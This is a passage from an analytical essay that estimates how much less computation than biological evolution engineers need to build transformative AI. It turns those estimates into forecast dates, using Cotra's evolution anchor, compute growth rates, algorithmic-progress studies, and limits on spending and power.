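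The amount of computation to count also depends on how the model controls the robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave language models several kinds of control, from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions. If a model only tells a robot to walk forward, another program has to move the legs, and the computation behind that program should be counted too.

These differences matter because forecasts have different targets. A system could greatly speed up research and still be bad at loading a dishwasher, but Shulman and Bostrom's target of matching people in virtually every domain depends on the ability that takes longest to develop. No system has yet met Cotra's target of transformative AI either. In 2020 she ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, and the same reasoning now counts against discounts much above 14 OOM for transformative AI with current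 algorithms. This reasoning is weaker for the newest models, which have had little time to affect the economy.

### Work already done in human text

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, and AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. Critics can therefore object that the subtraction counts work done by evolution and human culture as the engineers' own.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea. People keep and pass on only some of what they write. The paper proves that a model trained to predict the next word of the surviving text learns that text's patterns directly, without repeating the selection, if the model can represent them. Suppose mathematicians publish one in every thousand arguments they try. A program searching for publishable arguments by trial and error would need about a thousand attempts for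 each, while a model trained on published arguments could often produce one on its first attempt. The subtraction would count those 3 OOM as the engineers' saving, although mathematicians did the selecting.

The inherited work could be very large. About 10^11 people have ever lived, and at Cotra's estimate of 10^24 FLOP for 32 years of life, their brains performed roughly 10^35 FLOP. Adding all of this to a language model's training computation would reduce its discount from 14 to 6 OOM, but that counts too much, since most people left no writing. If only a thousandth of human thought contributed to what models learn from text, the discount would be 9 OOM.

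The test should not also add evolution's own 10^41 FLOP, even though only evolved brains could have written the text. If it did, it would measure nothing, because the discount would be zero or less for any system trained on human writing, however efficiently engineers trained it.

A good reply to the objection is that most forecasters want to know how much computation somebody has to buy, and the next developer can use the same text without redoing the thinking behind it. For that purpose, the achieved discount of 12 to 14 OOM is the right figure for the abilities current systems have, whatever the source of the savings.

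The comparison with people is also less one-sided than it seems, because babies may inherit some knowledge from evolution, as Cotra suggested. A model may learn some of that knowledge from its training text.

The reply works only where people have left a useful record. They have written down many proofs and computer programs, but very little about the force each finger applies to a wet plate. This may partly explain why models are better at mathematics than at housework, although language models have been used successfully to control robots, which suggests that some of what they learn from text carries over. For abilities with no such record, a forecaster can't assume that the discount achieved in mathematics will apply.

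### Learning to walk without human data

The reply also fails for the project Shulman and Bostrom considered, in which engineers would evolve minds in a simulation without human text. Systems that learn without human examples are better evidence for that case.

One such system is *nanoG1*, a program that makes a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid walk. It started from random parameters and learned by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or recordings of human movement, in 58.9 seconds on one graphics processor. If the processor performed 10^15 FLOP/s, this took about 6 × 10^16 FLOP, which is 24 OOM below the evolutionary total.

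That gap is close to the 25 OOM that Shulman and Bostrom gave as their largest example, but it doesn't support such a discount. The program can walk at a commanded speed and turn, while an animal also has to decide where to go. Its developer first needed a 6.1-hour run, then spent six days adapting the simulator and the training method. If one processor ran throughout those six days, the total would be about 5 × 10^20 FLOP and the gap would shrink to 20 OOM. The developer also used a reward that scored how well the robot followed commands, a far clearer signal than whether an animal survives to breed.

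The example shows that engineers can save an enormous amount of computation on a single skill when they know exactly what to reward. To measure the discount for repeating evolution as a whole, they would have to produce a wide range of animal abilities without human text or a separate reward for each ability. None of the systems in this comparison did that, so a forecaster can't use their training computation to measure that discount.

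## Turning a discount into a date

To turn a discount into a date, a forecaster also has to know how much computation a project can use now and how quickly that amount grows:

years = (log10(evolutionary total) − discount − log10(computation available now)) ÷ growth in OOM per year

The answer is the number of years until somebody can use that much computation. Transformative AI could arrive later if a project lacks suitable training data, or sooner if another method needs less computation.

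Most sources give growth as a yearly multiple. Computation that grows fourfold a year gains log10(4) = 0.6 OOM a year, or one OOM every 1.7 years. At that rate, each OOM of discount makes the forecast date 1.7 years earlier.

The evolutionary total and the available computation must be in the same unit. Comparing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP directly with the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s overstates the gap by 7.5 OOM, which would add 50 years to the forecast at 2012's growth rate.

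### The 2012 figures

Shulman and Bostrom gave speeds, which can go straight into the formula as long as every run lasts a year. With the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s and growth of one OOM every 6.7 years, the calculation from the top of their range is

no discount: (44 − 0 − 16) × 6.7 ≈ 188 years

a discount of 25 OOM: (44 − 25 − 16) × 6.7 ≈ 20 years

Counting from 2012, the dates are 2200 and 2032. The table adds their other two examples and the corrected low end of the range.

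| Discount | Wait from 10^34 FLOP/s | Wait from 10^44 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121 years | 188 years |
| 5 OOM | 87 years | 154 years |
| 10 OOM | 54 years | 121 years |
| 25 OOM | None | 20 years |

A longer run doesn't help much. If a project runs its computer for ten years instead of one, it needs a tenth of the speed and can start 6.7 years earlier, but the run takes nine more years, so the project finishes more than two years later.

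The rate of 6.7 years per OOM accounts for better hardware but not bigger budgets, so the waits based on it are too long. The largest known AI data centre can perform about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 5.2 OOM more than the K computer could 14 years earlier. That is one OOM every 2.7 years, although part of the gain comes from AI chips doing less precise arithmetic. At that rate, the 188-year wait would fall to about 76 years.

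### Dates from a 2020 start

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, which is 18 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's evolutionary total. Forecasters project forward from there using effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since a base year. For example, a project with ten times the physical computation of a 2020 project, and algorithms that need a third as much computation for the same result, has 30 times the effective compute.

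*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares two growth rates for effective compute. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox estimated 10.7-fold a year in his 2025 report card on Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections of what AI companies planned to do.

Crox's figure combines 3.6-fold annual growth in physical computation with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year. Cotra and Davidson's figure, coincidentally also 3.6-fold, includes both kinds of growth. They expected algorithms to improve only 1.3-fold a year, which leaves about 2.8-fold for physical computation, so most of the difference between the two combined rates comes from algorithms. Crox ran Davidson's model with updated inputs and got AGI in 2030, whereas Davidson's own median was 2043.

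One OOM takes 1.8 years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate.

| Discount from 10^41 FLOP | Requirement with 2020 methods | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^41 FLOP | 2052 | 2037 |
| 5 OOM | 10^36 FLOP | 2043 | 2033 |
| 10 OOM | 10^31 FLOP | 2034 | 2028 |
| 15 OOM | 10^26 FLOP | 2025 | 2023 |

Both dates for a discount of 15 OOM have passed, and a discount of 11 OOM gives late 2026 at the faster rate. The world economy isn't yet growing ten times as fast as before, so either discounts this large are wrong for transformative AI or something besides computation was also missing. This objection doesn't apply to Byrnes's discount of 15 to 16 OOM, because he assumed an algorithm that nobody had found.

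The choice of growth rate matters less when the discount is large. With no discount, the two growth rates give dates 15 years apart, but with a discount of 10 orders of magnitude the dates are less than seven years apart.

### Spending, chips and power

The dates for small discounts depend on growth continuing for decades, but it can't continue at either rate indefinitely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in the largest runs at about fivefold a year. Most of that growth therefore came from companies spending more and training for longer, and only a small part from cheaper hardware.

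Cotra assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest economy's annual output on a training run. For the United States today, that is about $300 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending is growing fourfold a year. If that continued, its yearly spending would pass $300 billion in early 2028. A single training run uses only part of a company's computing, so runs could keep growing for some years after that.

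Hardware prices may also fall more slowly than in the past. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after falling by 6 OOM, which would take 50 years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* calls this too optimistic, since one analysis found that prices had halved only every 3.5 years in the previous decade. At that slower rate, prices would take 11.6 years to fall by one OOM, rather than 8.3. A reader replied that prices for AI training could fall faster than prices for computing in general, because chipmakers were designing chips specifically for AI.

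Another reader pointed out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A leading factory cost $17 billion in 2020. If both trends continued, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year. Manufacturers would have to settle for cheaper factories long before that. Factories have become more productive as their costs rose, so chip prices haven't risen at the same pace. The readers who discussed this agreed that smaller factories would probably be substantially less productive per dollar.

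Power limits the physical part of effective compute. A current AI chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on roughly a kilowatt, or 10^12 FLOP per joule. With no discount and 10.7-fold growth, the run in 2037 would use about 5 × 10^32 physical FLOP, and better algorithms would supply the rest of the effective compute. On today's chips, the run would take as much electricity as the world generates in five years. If chips became 1.5 times as efficient each year, it would take about 6% of one year's electricity, which is enormous but conceivable.

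The date of 2052 is less plausible, even though it is later. With slower algorithmic progress, hardware has to supply more of the 18 OOM, and the run would need about 2 × 10^37 physical FLOP. On today's chips, it would use as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in about four years. Landauer's principle, the physical limit behind Erdil's energy bound, would let ordinary chips become at most about 5.5 to 6.5 OOM more efficient. Even at that limit, the run would use between 6% and 60% of the world's annual electricity.

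To see how such limits change the dates, suppose that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030, when algorithms have improved by 5 OOM, Cotra's cap for the evolution anchor. Physical computation then keeps growing 3.6-fold a year until 2035. By then a run would cost about $330 billion, assuming Cotra's 2019 price of $10 million for 10^24 FLOP and a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in computation per dollar. After 2035, computation grows only as hardware gets cheaper, so each further OOM takes 5.7 years.

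If growth slows, the date with no discount moves from 2037 to 2061. With a discount of 5 OOM, it moves only from 2033 to 2034, and with larger discounts it doesn't change, because enough computation is available before the slowdown. The first 5 OOM of discount therefore bring the date forward by 27 years instead of five. Whether the discount is 0 or 5 OOM matters much more to a forecaster who expects growth to slow than to one who expects the recent trend to continue.

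### Counting algorithmic progress twice

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Cotra converted algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute. Effective compute measured from 2020 therefore already includes all algorithmic improvements since then. The discount must also assume 2020 methods, or the forecaster will count those improvements twice.

Suppose that engineers using 2020 methods could save 5 OOM compared with evolution, and that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since. Six years of this adds 2.9 OOM, so the discount for 2026 methods is 7.9 OOM. There are two correct ways to find the date. One starts from 2020, with 2020 methods:

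(41 − 5 − 23) ÷ 1.03 = 12.6 years after 2020

The other starts from 2026, with 2026 methods and the physical computation available by then, about 10^26.3 FLOP:

(41 − 7.9 − 26.3) ÷ 1.03 = 6.6 years after 2026

Both give 2033. The mistake is to combine the newer discount with the older starting point:

(41 − 7.9 − 23) ÷ 1.03 = 9.8 years after 2020

This gives 2030, almost three years too early. At 3.6-fold growth, the same 2.9 OOM would be worth about five years.

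Forecasters can easily make this mistake with the 14 OOM discount calculated from recent AI systems, because around 3 of those OOM come from progress after 2020. To use all 14, they have to start from 2026 and count only the physical computation available that year.

### How fast algorithms have improved

Cotra's two-year halving time for the evolution hypothesis means that algorithms become 1.4 times as efficient each year. Measured rates are much faster. Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covered 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that study's result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Even the upper bound is shorter than Cotra's two years. For image recognition, a 2022 study found a halving time of nine months, compared with the 16 months Cotra had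 relied on.

Most newer estimates for language models are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-risk nonprofit, finds 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho revised his best guess to tenfold a year and gave an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

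In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models and tried to separate improvements shared by the whole field from those specific to particular companies. The shared improvements reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 a year.

The last column of the table shows when each rate would use up 5 OOM of improvement, starting from 2020.

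| Estimate | Improvement per year | Halving time | 5 OOM used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, evolution hypothesis | 1.4-fold | 24 months | 2053 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 2032 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 7 months | 2029 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 5 months | 2026 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 4 months | 2025 |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16-fold | 3 months | 2024 |
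| MIRI, higher figure | 60-fold | 2 months | 2023 |

If the fastest estimates and Cotra's cap were both right, algorithms would have stopped improving by now. But Ho noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Either the cap is too low, or the fast estimates measure something other than what Cotra meant to cap.

MIRI's figures describe catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to repeat what another developer has already achieved. Mertens and colleagues found that catching up was very different from advancing the frontier. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. But 80 to 90% of the best models' performance came from the amount of computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best early model and the best late one. A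 forecast of the first transformative model depends on progress at the frontier, so the 60-fold rate doesn't belong in the date formula.

Researchers also dispute whether better algorithms save the same proportion of computation at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that others from the literature would add less than another factor of ten.

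Most of the missing gain seemed to depend on scale. When the researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to 2023, they attributed 88% of the gain they could reconstruct to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Ho finds this persuasive but not conclusive, because the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion is about runs of 10^23 FLOP.

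If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what looks like yearly algorithmic progress comes from using the same ideas on larger runs, and it would slow down when spending did. Forecasters therefore couldn't treat hardware and algorithms as separate sources of growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar result from a different assumption, that researchers need computation for experiments to find better algorithms. The measured rate also depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. Progress can look exponential compared with one and be zero compared with another, so a rate measured from LSTMs may be a poor estimate of progress over evolutionary search.

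In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better training data explains most of the measured improvement. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages, but they now select text carefully and generate some of it with other models. A project that evolved minds in a simulation would have no text to improve, so even a threefold yearly rate could be too high for the evolution anchor.

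When the discount is small, the date depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year and there is no discount, the date is 2045 at Cotra's rate, 2037 if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and 2032 if they become ten times as efficient. At the middle rate, changing the discount by 5 OOM would move the date by only five years.

### The discount inside a weighted forecast

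All these dates come from the evolution anchor alone. Cotra's report gives that anchor a weight of 10%, so changing the discount can shift the overall probability of having enough computation by a given year by at most 10 percentage points.

Realistic changes to the forecast are smaller. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it will reach about 10^39.5 FLOP in 2036. If the requirement under the evolution hypothesis follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, the chance that this is enough is 38% with no discount and 76% with a discount of 5 orders of magnitude. Because the evolution hypothesis has a 10% weight, that 38-point difference adds 3.8 points to the whole forecast. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the same discount adds only 1.7 points.

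Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's results gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 47% by 2050. The probability rises by an average of about two points a year, so an increase of four points brings the forecast forward by about two years. With the evolution anchor alone, the same five orders of magnitude moved the date by nine years at Cotra's growth rate.

Cotra tested her forecast by changing several inputs at once. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% with her conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with her aggressive inputs. Even if a discount added the full 10 points to her best guess, the result would be 28%, still far below 45%. Most of the range must therefore come from other inputs, such as the weights on hypotheses with lower compute requirements, growth in spending, and progress in hardware and algorithms.

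In another test, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's distribution of requirements but replaced her growth inputs with forecasts of computing prices and spending from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's participants included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. With the superforecasters' inputs, her model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas her own inputs had already given 47% by 2050. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance by 2070 at 3.75%, so they evidently didn't accept the rest of the model.

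Cotra gave each growth input a single value, so her final probabilities leave out her uncertainty about growth. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* and Marius Hobbhahn both criticised this. The comment concludes that a corrected forecast would be wider and later, but one reader pointed out that adding uncertainty also raises the chance of very early dates. A forecaster who gives the discount a careful distribution and then divides by one fixed growth rate makes the same mistake.

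### When the discount matters most

The discount matters more to forecasters who reject the hypotheses that require less computation. If someone thinks that neither ordinary neural networks nor anything based on a human lifetime or genome can produce transformative AI, only two of Cotra's hypotheses remain, the evolution anchor and the possibility of an even higher requirement. They started with equal weights, so each now has 50%. A discount of 5 OOM can then add up to 19 points to the probability of transformative AI by a given year, instead of about four. If the same person keeps the hypothesis of neural networks trained on year-long tasks, the evolution anchor's weight is 29% and the discount can add about 11 points.

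Ahuja and Schmidt observe that people who are sceptical of transformative AI may put more trust in estimates close to the evolution anchor. These people are also the most likely to expect slower growth in computation, so each OOM corresponds to more years in their forecasts. For them, the size of the discount can determine whether transformative AI seems likely within their lifetimes.

When the total serves as an upper bound, as it does for Karnofsky, it should have no discount, so its date depends entirely on growth. The date is 2037 with the recent trend and 2061 with the limits on algorithms and spending described above. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, projects don't come close to affording evolution's computation by 2100 under Cotra's conservative inputs. Subtracting 5 OOM from the bound in the case with limits would move the date from 2061 to 2034,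 which would be 27 years too early if engineers turned out to save no computation.
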